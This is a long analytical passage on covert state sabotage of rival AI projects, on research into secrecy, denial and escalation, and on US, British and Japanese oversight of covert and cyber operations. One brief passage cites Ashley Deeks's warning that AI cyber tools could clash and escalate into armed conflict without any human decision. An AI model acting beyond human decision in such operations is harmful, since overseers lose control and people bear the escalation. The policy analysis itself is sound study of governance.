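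Leal and Musgrave's finding about damage conflicts with that of Hedgecock and Sukin, who found no evidence that scale mattered. If Leal and Musgrave are right, secrecy is less useful in a conflict over AI than it was in Korea. A corrupted training run would be easier to hide than a missile strike on a data centre, but it kills nobody, so the public might not demand a strong response even if it knew. A missile strike would provoke much stronger demands, but nobody could hide it.

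The argument also assumes that the public is more warlike than its leaders. Much of the earlier research on secrecy assumes the opposite, that leaders hide military action because voters would oppose it. Schuessler asks how both can be true, and suggests that the public may be too reluctant to fight in peacetime and too eager once a war has begun. Carson replies that leaders can use secrecy against hawks on one occasion and doves on another. He designed his theory for crises and wars already under way.

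This matters for the United States and China, which are at peace. An American government that secretly sabotaged a Chinese AI project might be hiding it from voters who wanted a harsher policy, but it might equally be hiding it from voters who wanted no sabotage at all. In the second case, secrecy would prevent citizens from stopping a risky policy, and the government could still say it kept quiet to prevent escalation.

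Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in the H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable, doubts that elected leaders would gain much politically from hiding an attack. A leader who appears to do nothing about a serious threat may look weak. If the operation leaks, voters may feel the leader evaded the normal checks on executive power, even if they approve of the operation. Weeks notes that the book contains only one important case of a democracy intervening covertly without also intervening openly, the American operation in Afghanistan from 1980.

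Carson concedes that covert action can create a mistaken impression of weakness. He answers that leaders can combine modest public measures with secret ones, as Lyndon Johnson did by fighting openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. They can also use closed briefings to show hawkish legislators that they are doing more than the public can see. Such a briefing would inform some legislators, but would not necessarily invite them to question whether the operation was wise.

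### Denials that few people believe

People who never hear of an attack cannot demand retaliation for it, so complete secrecy relieves leaders of public pressure but also removes the public's influence over the response. It is harder to explain why governments often keep denying acts that are already public knowledge, as Russia did when its soldiers fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Bloch and McManus ran three experiments with representative samples of Americans to find out whether obvious lies still reduce the demand for retaliation. Each participant read a fictional news report in which a foreign navy sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and independent observers identified the attacker. Half read that the accused government admitted the attack, and the other half read that it denied responsibility.

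The first experiment had 954 participants and named Iran as the attacker. The denial lowered support for escalation by almost 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent. A second experiment, with 477 participants, named Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States, and the effect was about 50 per cent larger.

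The scenario in a third experiment, with 492 participants, again named Iran but added evidence from eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative journalism. The effect was less than a quarter of its size in the first experiment and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In an earlier experiment whose scenario was an explosion at a NATO base, Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference between a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

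These results give some support to the idea that leaders can reduce pressure without hiding the attack completely. However, Bloch and McManus compared a denial with an open admission, and they expect silence or a vague statement to have a smaller effect than a full denial. The results are therefore stronger evidence about governments that lie than about governments that refuse to comment.

The denials are also a problem for democratic accountability because they worked partly by making some people doubt true evidence. Doubt about who was responsible explained 32 per cent of the drop in support for escalation in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. These people might have supported less retaliation even with accurate information, but the denial gave them a false reason to do so.

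Participants also worried less about their country's reputation after a denial. An open admission can look like a dare, whereas a denial lets the victim hold back without seeming to back down. Two governments could get some of this benefit without deceiving anyone, for instance if neither boasted about attacks or issued public ultimatums.

Denials are probably less useful between enemies. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports that when people are unsure who carried out a cyberattack, they judge by their existing political views of the suspected country, so they give rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than allies. An American who distrusts China might blame it for a failed training run long before any government did.

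### Whether a hidden attack signals restraint

Carson's theory depends on signals between rivals as well as on public opinion. He argues that an attacker that hides its role shows its rival that it cares enough to act but wants to avoid an open confrontation. Even after it is exposed, the attacker can send the same signal by refusing to admit the obvious. In his reply to the reviewers, he points to recent exchanges between Iran and the United States, in which observers took covert reactions as a sign of wanting to calm the conflict and overt ones as an invitation to expand it.

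In Korea, the Soviet Union showed restraint as well as staying silent. It kept its pilots away from enemy territory, even though this meant giving up military opportunities, and American commanders could observe where the fighters did and did not fly. This was better evidence of restraint than a denial, which an attacker can easily issue. A state that sabotaged an AI project could offer similar evidence by damaging one training run and leaving the power supply alone, but only if the victim could tell that the choice was deliberate.

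Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied responses to attacks that are easy to deny by asking 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to imagine an attack on American forces in Somalia. The attack caused four military and eight civilian casualties. It was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose from the same list of responses, which ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on the state responsible.

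After cyberattacks, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose a response that the researchers counted as escalation, compared with 5.0 per cent after armed attacks. But the cadets preferred milder retaliation against attacks that were easier to deny. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27 per cent wanted a physical strike on Iran. Only 7 per cent wanted one when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, although 71 per cent of the cadets given that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong.

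Cadets' escalation rates differed partly because of how the researchers defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force, or answered a proxy group's attack by targeting the group's sponsor. A cadet who read about a physical attack by Iran's army could not escalate under this definition.

Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this by comparing the answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, the cadets chose escalation 54 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack by the same group, they chose it 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent at random. So the pattern is real, but weaker than it appears from the raw percentages.

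The study suggests that hidden attacks in a conflict over AI might lead to many small acts of retaliation instead of a few large ones. Carson's argument implies that the retaliation would be small, but not that it would be frequent. But the cadets were choosing how to punish Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, in a conflict far from either country. They might be more cautious with China, or more aggressive if they believed its next AI model threatened American survival.

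The victim may also see a hidden attack as a sign that the attacker expects to escape punishment and will do more unless stopped, rather than as restraint. Sukin and Hedgecock give this as one reason deniable attacks might provoke escalation, since the attacker could take a mild response to mean that it is free to continue. Spying adds to the uncertainty, because a laboratory that finds foreign software in its network may not know whether the intruder wanted to copy its model or was preparing to ruin the next training run.

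Defenders of secrecy can reply that public attacks can be misread too, and that rivals can explain themselves privately. But a government that privately explains an attack must admit to it, and its rival could publish the admission later.

### The size of hidden conflicts

Carson tests his theory on 16 interventions in the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the war in Afghanistan. By his count, it correctly explains both what the governments did and why in 12 of them, which is a good record given that governments tried to hide these decisions. The cases show that fear of escalation often led governments to choose secrecy. It is harder to establish whether the wars would have grown without secrecy.

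The reviewers question whether the second conclusion follows from the first. Reiter argues that a covert force must be fairly small to stay hidden, so the need for concealment, rather than any calming effect of secrecy, may explain why a covert intervention is limited. He also warns that the surviving evidence is patchy, especially for small operations and those of authoritarian states. Weeks suggests that authoritarian leaders may be more willing both to take risks and to act covertly, which could create a misleading link between the danger of escalation and the use of secrecy. Carson answers that democratic presidents, party leaders and dictators all used covert intervention, so the type of government cannot explain the overall pattern.

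The Hudson Institute's reviewer objects more broadly that governments intervene to achieve political aims rather than to keep conflicts small. A wish to avoid escalation affects only how they pursue those aims. If a government cannot achieve its aim secretly, it may give up secrecy before it gives up the aim.

Evidence from cyber conflict is somewhat encouraging. Sukin and Hedgecock cite Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who studied public cyber intrusions in the Gulf and found that states preferred to save face and calm the situation even when they were confident they knew who had attacked them. Sukin and Hedgecock also describe a war game at the US Naval War College in which officers used cyber operations cautiously because they feared retaliation.

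States sometimes answer cyber operations with physical force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that Hamas was using for cyber operations. The Atlantic Council (2021) discusses this strike alongside American airstrikes on Islamic State hackers. In both cases the sides were already fighting with conventional weapons. The West Point study also suggests a risk of escalation, since about a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force. The firebreak seems to make escalation less likely without preventing it.

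None of these cases involved an attempt to stop a rival from gaining a technology that might decide the balance of power. Stuxnet comes closer, because it was meant to slow a nuclear programme. Open war did not break out between Iran and the suspected sponsors after researchers exposed it, but Iran was much weaker than the United States.

### How secrecy can encourage attacks and make exposure worse

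If secrecy makes an attack less risky for the attacker, leaders will have less reason to avoid attacking. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when one expects to escape some of the consequences. Covert methods could therefore make attacks more frequent, and a series of hidden operations could raise the overall risk of war even if each one is less likely to start a war than an open attack.

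A defender of secrecy could reply that covert action should be compared with what states would otherwise do. A state determined to stop a rival's AI project might use missiles if it could not act covertly. This is plausible for a state that fears for its survival. It is less plausible for a state that only wants its companies to stay ahead, because it would probably not bomb a data centre but might well corrupt a training run if it expected no consequences.

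Weeks similarly asks why leaders choose risky interventions in the first place. Secrecy may help them manage a danger that they created. Carson replies that the danger also depends on the leader's opponent and outside powers, not only on the leader's earlier choices. This is also true of AI rivals, but the moral hazard remains because both rivals may find covert attacks tempting.

Secrecy can also fail at a bad moment, as it did when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane shortly before a summit in 1960. If, during a crisis over Taiwan, a newspaper revealed two years of sabotage, voters would learn about many attacks at once and that their own government had concealed them. Leaders would then face the public anger and pressure that secrecy had helped them avoid, with less public trust and little time to explain.

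Exposure has become more likely since the Korean War. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and private intelligence firms among the causes, and cites Bellingcat, an investigative group that apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. An AI company's engineers or the security firms that examine its networks could also expose sabotage.

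Carson answers that governments can still limit a conflict by refusing to acknowledge what everyone knows. Silence may also have legal value. Winter-Levy cites the scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that unacknowledged acts cannot count as the state practice from which customary international law develops. A state that openly defended the sabotage of data centres would help make it lawful for others. Still, Bloch and McManus found that denials lost most of their effect once the evidence became very strong. Governments that rely on an open secret would therefore have the least protection after a thorough exposure.

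### Deterrence depends on communication

Secrecy conflicts with deterrence because MAIM can restrain states only if they expect sabotage. Sabotage that looks like an accidental software fault may delay an AI project, but it cannot deter the people running it, who will fix the apparent fault and start again. To deter them, the attacker has to let their government know that it can sabotage the project and under what conditions it would.

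A state can deliver a threat in private. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met privately with the Soviet ambassador. He warned that the United States would remove the missiles from Cuba if the Soviet Union did not, and said that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. The Soviet leaders could give way without answering a new public ultimatum. But a private threat may be less convincing than a public one, because a leader who fails to carry it out will not lose face at home.

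*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a formal model of retaliation when the attacker's identity is uncertain, supports communicating early. In the model, a defender deters attacks better if it can commit to a retaliation strategy in advance, though that strategy should not always promise more retaliation after every sign of an attack. Better attribution can weaken deterrence if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute. The same can happen if the defender seeks too much certainty, because attackers who know that it waits for near-certain proof may expect to escape punishment whenever they leave some doubt.

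The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts that the threat of sabotage can deter states as nuclear weapons do. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), he argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is hard for a rival to observe. States would be unsure what conduct would trigger sabotage and whether it would work. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information or perfectly clear red lines, and that states can clarify what they will not tolerate.

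The reply is persuasive on whether red lines must be precise, since nuclear powers have also left some of theirs vague. But clarifying a red line helps only if the people who might cross it know where it is. Private companies run the leading American AI projects, so if Washington and Beijing agreed privately on what would provoke sabotage, a company could cross the line without knowing it existed. The American government would have to tell at least the companies, and many more people would then know the secret.

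A public declaration would avoid this problem and let citizens debate the policy, but it might anger the rival. The response of China's Global Times to the CNAS report is a small piece of evidence for this. In September 2026 it presented the report's discussion of military strikes on Chinese data centres as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into "fantasies of force". It said China would not let the plan succeed, and warned that the global digital order would collapse if states began treating each other's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids as strategic threats.

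Open talk of attacks can evidently help a rival's press portray the other country as an aggressor, which might make compromise harder. But the article is weak evidence that publicity leads to escalation, because it was a newspaper commentary on a think tank's proposals, and harsh words are easy to print. It also called for open international cooperation on AI. A private threat from American officials might have alarmed Chinese leaders more than the report did, because the officials could have carried it out.

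### How a conflict over AI differs from the earlier cases

Carson's theory works best when neither side considers victory essential. Schuessler argues that great powers kept their role in these earlier wars secret because they could tolerate losing them, and that the United States and China would not do the same in a war over Taiwan. The Soviet Union and the United States could both have survived a defeat in Korea. If leaders believe that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate all others, they may doubt that their own state could survive losing the competition. They might then prefer an open attack that is likely to succeed over a hidden one that is likely to fail.

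That belief could be mistaken, and leaders may not hold it. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth and ordinary military advantage would have less at stake, and Carson's cases would be a better guide to its behaviour. The danger is greatest if one government thinks it is delaying a competitor's product while the other thinks it is fighting for its independence.

Leaders would probably also have less time to learn what a rival would tolerate. The air war in Korea lasted more than two years, long enough for each side to learn this about the other. A government that expected a rival to finish a decisive model within weeks would have to act before it could learn much from the rival's behaviour. Secrecy might help by sparing leaders public demands for an immediate response, but the main reason for haste would be the rival's project, which secrecy would not slow.

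Uncertainty about who carried out an attack tends to reduce public demand for retaliation, as Hedgecock and Sukin found, but it also makes a hidden attack a poor signal of restraint, because the victim cannot judge an attacker's intentions without knowing who the attacker is. American intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were flying over North Korea, so both governments understood what they were concealing. After a failed training run, by contrast, a government might suspect the wrong country, or suspect sabotage when the cause was a mistake in the code. If it retaliated in secret, few outsiders could correct the error.

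## What legislatures are told and what they can do

The legislators who oversee intelligence and defence are among the few outsiders who could catch a mistaken act of sabotage. In the United States, what they learn about an attack on a foreign AI project depends largely on which part of the government carries it out. To damage a foreign data centre, the CIA needs a written decision by the president and must usually inform two committees of Congress beforehand. Cyber Command, the part of the armed forces that attacks and defends computer networks, could do the same damage and inform different committees two days later.

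### What the law requires of the CIA

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of title 50, defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the American role is not meant to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Secretly corrupting a rival's training run would fit this definition. The procedure has four steps:

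1. The president determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination is called a finding. It must be in writing, though in an emergency the president can decide first and sign a finding within 48 hours.
2. The finding names every agency that will pay for the action or play a significant part in it, and states whether outsiders such as foreign governments will take part.
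3. The president reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts.
4. The agencies keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and the president reports any significant change in writing.

A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened, or one that would break an American statute. In deciding whether a change to an action is significant, the president must consider, among other things, the risk to life and the damage a leak would do to diplomatic relations. Moving from spoiling one training run to attacking a data centre's power supply would probably count as significant.

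The president can depart from the third step in two ways. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president may restrict the finding to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the most senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight leaders a new statement of reasons, and there is no limit on how many times the restriction can be renewed this way.

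The president can also act without telling anyone in Congress in advance. The law then requires a report "in a timely fashion", with an explanation, but sets no fixed deadline. In 1986 Ronald Reagan's Justice Department interpreted the same phrase in an earlier law as leaving the timing almost entirely to the president.

Even when Congress is fully notified of an intelligence activity, it has no veto, and the U.S. Code does not require the committees' approval before the activity starts. Congress's strongest formal power is over money, because section 3094 forbids agencies to spend on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. But denying funds takes a vote of both chambers and usually the president's signature, and most members would be voting on a secret programme they knew little about.

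Two less familiar provisions also matter for a conflict over AI. One requires the president to have a written plan, for each type of covert action, for responding if it becomes public. This puts something close to Treverton's question about exposure into law. The other forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. A president who sabotaged a foreign laboratory and then lied about it to voters would come close to breaking this rule, but could claim the lie was intended for the rival.

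### What the law requires of the armed forces

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. For years it was unclear whether this exclusion covered secret cyberattacks, until Congress decided in 2018 that it did. Under section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity and needs no presidential finding.

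The statute uses the word "clandestine" for operations that the government intends not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged, which is almost exactly how the other statute defines "covert". To qualify, an operation must also serve one of several purposes, such as carrying out an approved military plan or deterring attacks on the United States. Slowing a rival's AI research does not obviously serve any of these purposes. But the clause on military plans also mentions operations directed by the president or the defence secretary, which government lawyers could read broadly.

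The armed forces have used the change extensively. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what her forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

Congress gave itself a right to information in return. The defence secretary must brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter on military cyber operations. Section 395 of the U.S. Code also requires the secretary to notify the same committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation. Section 396 sets a similar deadline for the use of certain cyber weapons.

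An operation is sensitive if the armed forces direct it against a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and if it carries a medium or high risk of outcomes such as political retaliation or unwanted detection. The Pentagon rates the risks itself, so officials who underestimate the chance of retaliation may conclude that they do not have to notify Congress. It is also uncertain whether a private laboratory counts as part of a "country", so an attack on a data centre owned by Alibaba might not qualify, although one on a state-run Chinese data centre clearly would.

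The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress where possible before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours of doing so. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress has authorised the fighting. The resolution does not define hostilities, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of air strikes in Libya did not qualify, partly because American forces were in little danger. Lawyers could make the same argument more easily about corrupting a training run, especially since section 394 explicitly allows cyber operations "short of hostilities", but they could hardly make it about a missile strike on a data centre in China.

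### One act of sabotage by three routes

A US president who wanted to corrupt the training of an AI model in a rival state's largest data centre, and wanted nobody to acknowledge it, could assign the operation to the CIA, Cyber Command, an ally or a private contractor.

| Route | Who learns of it, and when | Can they consult staff? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, full notice | Both intelligence committees, before it starts | Yes, staff with security clearances | They can object, or seek a law denying funds |
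| CIA, limited notice | Eight leaders, before it starts | Little or not at all | They can object, but cannot easily explain to colleagues why funds should stop |
| Cyber Command | Armed services and appropriations committees, within 48 hours afterwards if it is "sensitive", otherwise at a quarterly briefing | Yes, staff with security clearances | Usually too late, though they can seek to deny funds for later operations |
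| Ally or contractor working for the CIA | The same people as for a CIA operation | As for a CIA operation | As for a CIA operation |
| Ally acting on its own decision | Perhaps nobody in Congress | Only if someone tells them | Only by restricting American help |

A president who chose the CIA would probably limit notice to the eight leaders, because an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be easy to describe as an extraordinary circumstance. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described some earlier restricted notices as oral and often cursory, with only one or two senior staff members present. Its *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) mentions briefings at which nobody took notes or kept a written record.

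Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing of this kind in 2003 on President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a copy of the letter in a secure place and could do little else. A leader would need technical help at least as badly to judge whether a foreign training run was about to produce superintelligence.

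The CIA must tell Congress about covert actions that others carry out on its behalf, including those by an allied service working under American direction. But if American officials only told the ally where the data centre was and about a flaw in its software, they could argue that the sabotage was the ally's own. The intelligence committees might then learn that the two services were sharing information, but not what the ally did with it.

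The rules are less clear for contractors. Those who work for the CIA are covered by its finding, but the 48-hour rule for cyber operations applies to actions "carried out by the armed forces", and the Pentagon might claim that this excludes an attack by a private company.

The US government has begun to use private hackers more openly. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme in which vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*. Officials from the justice and homeland security departments must approve each operation in writing. Part of the memorandum is classified. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by October the government had not settled how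 it would pay the companies or protect them legally.

The programme does not cover the AI projects of foreign states, but it builds a workforce that a later president could use against them. A president who did so through a law enforcement agency might try to avoid the finding required for covert action, because the definition of covert action also excludes traditional law enforcement.

Members of Congress who object to a secret sabotage campaign have few ways to tell the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But colleagues can punish a member who reveals secrets, and the agencies may stop sharing secrets with that member. Both chambers can also vote to release classified information. In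 2018 the House Intelligence Committee used its procedure to publish a memo criticising the FBI, but the majority party wanted the release and President Trump did not object. A minority that opposed a sabotage campaign could not count on the majority's support or the president's agreement not to object.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered B-52 bombers to attack North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, a neutral country bordering South Vietnam. The campaign, called Operation Menu, lasted until May 1970. The bombers flew more than 3,600 sorties and dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs.

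Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had a diplomatic reason to conceal the bombing of Cambodia. The country's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, resented the North Vietnamese troops there and had hinted to an American envoy that he would not object to some attacks on them. Historians dispute whether he meant heavy bombing. If Washington had announced the raids, Sihanouk would have had to protest, and might have had to demand that they stop. North Vietnam could not easily complain, because it denied having troops in Cambodia.

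The arrangement was close to tacit mutual secrecy. North Vietnam knew it was under attack, and Sihanouk had good reason to know too. The White House also had a domestic reason for silence, since news that Nixon was extending the war to another country would have angered the American anti-war movement.

Hiding the raids required false military records. For each raid, planners named a cover target in South Vietnam and routed the aircraft close to it. Radar operators on the ground then directed the bombers to drop their bombs over Cambodia. After the mission, the operators destroyed the papers showing the real target and filed a report that the bombs had hit the cover target. Many officers with security clearances who handled the ordinary reports did not know they were false.

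In May 1969 the New York Times reported that American bombers had struck Cambodia. The article provoked little reaction in Congress, and the government wiretapped officials and journalists to find the source. When Nixon announced in April 1970 that he was sending ground troops into Cambodia, he told Americans that the United States had until then respected the country's neutrality.

The administration told a few senior legislators about the bombing, mainly men who supported the war. Other members of the committees that funded the air force did not know. In early 1973 Major Hal Knight, a former radar supervisor who had burned some of the real records, wrote to Senator William Proxmire. Knight testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that July, and the Pentagon then confirmed the raids. It had previously given the committee classified figures that showed no bombing in Cambodia before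 May 1970. Closed oversight had failed in its basic purpose because the secret documents the committee received were false.

In June 1973, before Knight testified, Congress responded to the fighting it knew about by voting to cut off money for combat in Cambodia and its neighbours from 15 August. The vote shows that legislators could use their power over funds, but they did so four years after the secret raids began.

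Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto in November 1973. Its supporters had been working on it for years because of the wider war, and the disclosures about Cambodia strengthened their case. In 1974 the Hughes-Ryan Amendment introduced the presidential finding for covert action, mainly in response to reports of CIA activity in Chile. After the Iran-Contra affair, Congress passed a 1991 law that, as amended, requires findings to be in writing and forbids retroactive ones.

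Few officials faced consequences. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment that accused Nixon of concealing the bombing of Cambodia. Some members who opposed the article argued that congressional leaders had known about the raids. Telling a few sympathetic legislators had helped protect the president, even though they could not speak for Congress.

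Secret sabotage of a foreign AI project would not need thousands of flights or hundreds of people willing to falsify reports. A witness like Knight would therefore be less likely to come forward, though this is an inference from one military campaign. Under current law, Congress would have to be notified of a similar campaign much sooner, but it would still rely on the military to report accurately.

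### AI tools inside secret operations

The officials who write those reports may not fully understand what happened either. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret government harder to oversee. Classification already hides national security decisions from most outsiders. Many AI systems also produce results that their users cannot explain, so officials who use one in a classified operation may not know why it recommended a particular decision.

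*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) gives examples from the book of how this hampers each overseer. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it decided by itself, or whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that Congress may have little interest in investigating, because members of both parties regard AI as essential to winning a new cold war with China.

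Secret sabotage could involve AI in at least two ways. An intelligence agency might use one AI tool to estimate how close a rival is to a dangerous model, and the attackers might use another to choose where and when to strike inside the rival's network. In *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her argument in Just Security, Deeks warns that American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate to an armed conflict "without any affirmative human decision to do so". A committee that received notice two days after such a clash would learn of the conflict only after it had begun.

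Deeks proposes a framework statute modelled on the covert action law. It would restrict high-risk AI in national security, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require the executive to report on its use of AI much as it reports on covert action and risky cyberattacks. Some AI decisions would trigger a notice like the one in the War Powers Resolution. A joint committee of Congress with permanent staff would provide technical expertise. She also wants the executive to practise "radical transparency" about how it intends to use AI.

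Faiza Patel, who helps direct the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, thinks this would improve on current practice but sees several problems. Covert action law assumes a distinct event that someone can report, whereas an AI system may run continuously and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to define which decisions deserve notice. It is also unclear whether legislators would need the training data, test results or simulations, and whether they or their staff could interpret them.

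Her objection applies only partly to sabotage. Deciding to break into a foreign data centre is a distinct event, and a finding could record it. But if the tool stays in the network for months and changes its methods, Congress would need a rule for when its behaviour amounts to a significant change in the operation. A sensible rule might require notice whenever the tool spreads to a new target or disables equipment the finding did not mention.

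Patel is also sceptical of the transparency Deeks asks for, since agencies could publish vague assurances. She cites the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance as a stronger model. Congress required officials to review the court's important rulings for release, and the public learned how some secret programmes worked from the partly redacted versions. Officials could similarly publish unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile.

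Deeks suggests that technology companies and foreign allies might also check the executive. Patel doubts this for companies, because they are pressing the government to buy more AI and resist regulation. But companies would be likely targets of retaliation in a conflict over AI, so they would have some reason to object to sabotage, though those that depend on government contracts may prefer to say nothing.

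### Notice in 2025 and 2026

Recent practice suggests that American presidents will interpret their duties to Congress narrowly. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) compares that attack with two other military operations. The administration did not notify the eight leaders before American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It also did not notify Congress before American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that telling legislators could have put the mission and American troops' lives at risk.

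Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, Secretary of State Rubio briefed the eight congressional leaders, then telephoned them the night before and reached seven. The Pentagon briefed the armed services committees after the strikes had begun. Some members could therefore question officials in advance, but they had no vote on the attack.

These were open military attacks, so they do not show whether the administration obeys the law on covert action. According to MEAWW's *Rep Jim Himes claims Trump ignored Congress in Venezuela operation*, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained of "zero outreach", while his Republican counterpart in the Senate was in regular contact with the administration. Republicans replied that the law did not require the briefings. Rubio's argument about leaks would apply equally to sabotage, because a rival warned early could remove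 the attacker's software.

In October 2025, Himes and his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, wrote that their committees had received "virtually no information" about the spy agencies' part in American attacks on alleged drug boats. They called this a clear violation of the duty to keep the committees informed, according to the Daily Herald's *Top Democrats demand details of spy agencies’ role in boat strikes*. The administration had also not given Congress the legal opinion that it said justified the strikes.

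The following February, Senator Warner's office (2026) described another dispute, in which a whistleblower's complaint had taken more than nine months to reach Congress. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report discussed in the complaint, the agencies said they could not provide an unredacted copy. Both accounts come from Democrats opposing a Republican administration, but the executive could have produced the documents in question if the accounts were unfounded.

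Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, plans to examine covert efforts overseas and the administration's relationships with intelligence contractors, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*. The committee will also look into claims that officials punished analysts for unwelcome conclusions. At a November hearing on a series of technology outages, members of another House committee warned of further investigations.

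NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) explains that the new majorities will be able to demand records and compel witnesses to testify. *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout* (Reid, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, supports impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the Iran war and other matters. Removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The administration has said it will fight the investigations.

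Julia Curlee's *After Good Faith*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare that also appeared in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that Congress has long deferred to presidents on foreign policy because it assumed they acted in good faith, and that it should now stop. A less deferential congressional committee could ask directly whether the United States has sabotaged foreign AI projects.

### Britain and Japan

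Britain's Parliament has less power over secret operations than Congress does. Its Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. A 2013 law lets the committee examine operations, but generally only those that have ended and are of significant national interest. Ministers have no duty to tell it about an operation beforehand and can withhold sensitive information from it.

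The prime minister can also remove material from the committee's reports before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government denied it access to intelligence officers it wanted to question. It still published its findings, including evidence that British personnel had been involved in hundreds of cases in which other countries mistreated detainees.

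If Britain sabotaged an AI project, the committee might therefore learn of it only after the damage was done, and would need ministers' cooperation to investigate. Yet Britain comes close to declaring its general policy while keeping its operations secret. In 2023 the National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, published a description of its methods and principles without naming particular operations.

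Japan has gone further in requiring outside approval. In May 2025 its parliament, the Diet, passed a law on "active cyber defence" that allows the police and armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. If there is no time, officials must inform it afterwards. The commission reports to the Diet every year.

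Neither the CIA nor Cyber Command needs approval from an independent body before an attack. Japan's law is also a declared policy, which legislators debated in public partly because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications and restricts the use of force. But the Diet receives a yearly report rather than notice of each operation, and the commission has little record by which to judge its independence. The law is meant to stop cyberattacks, and would not obviously permit Japan to sabotage a foreign laboratory just because the laboratory's AI was advancing too fast.

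### Whether closed oversight restrains presidents

The best argument for closed oversight is that it can stop a bad operation without revealing it to the rival. A president who must sign a finding and defend it to political opponents may drop a weak plan before anyone sees it. In 2004, the press reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan to covertly help favoured candidates in Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, one of the eight leaders, objected. She could not veto the plan, but the administration apparently did not want to proceed over her opposition.

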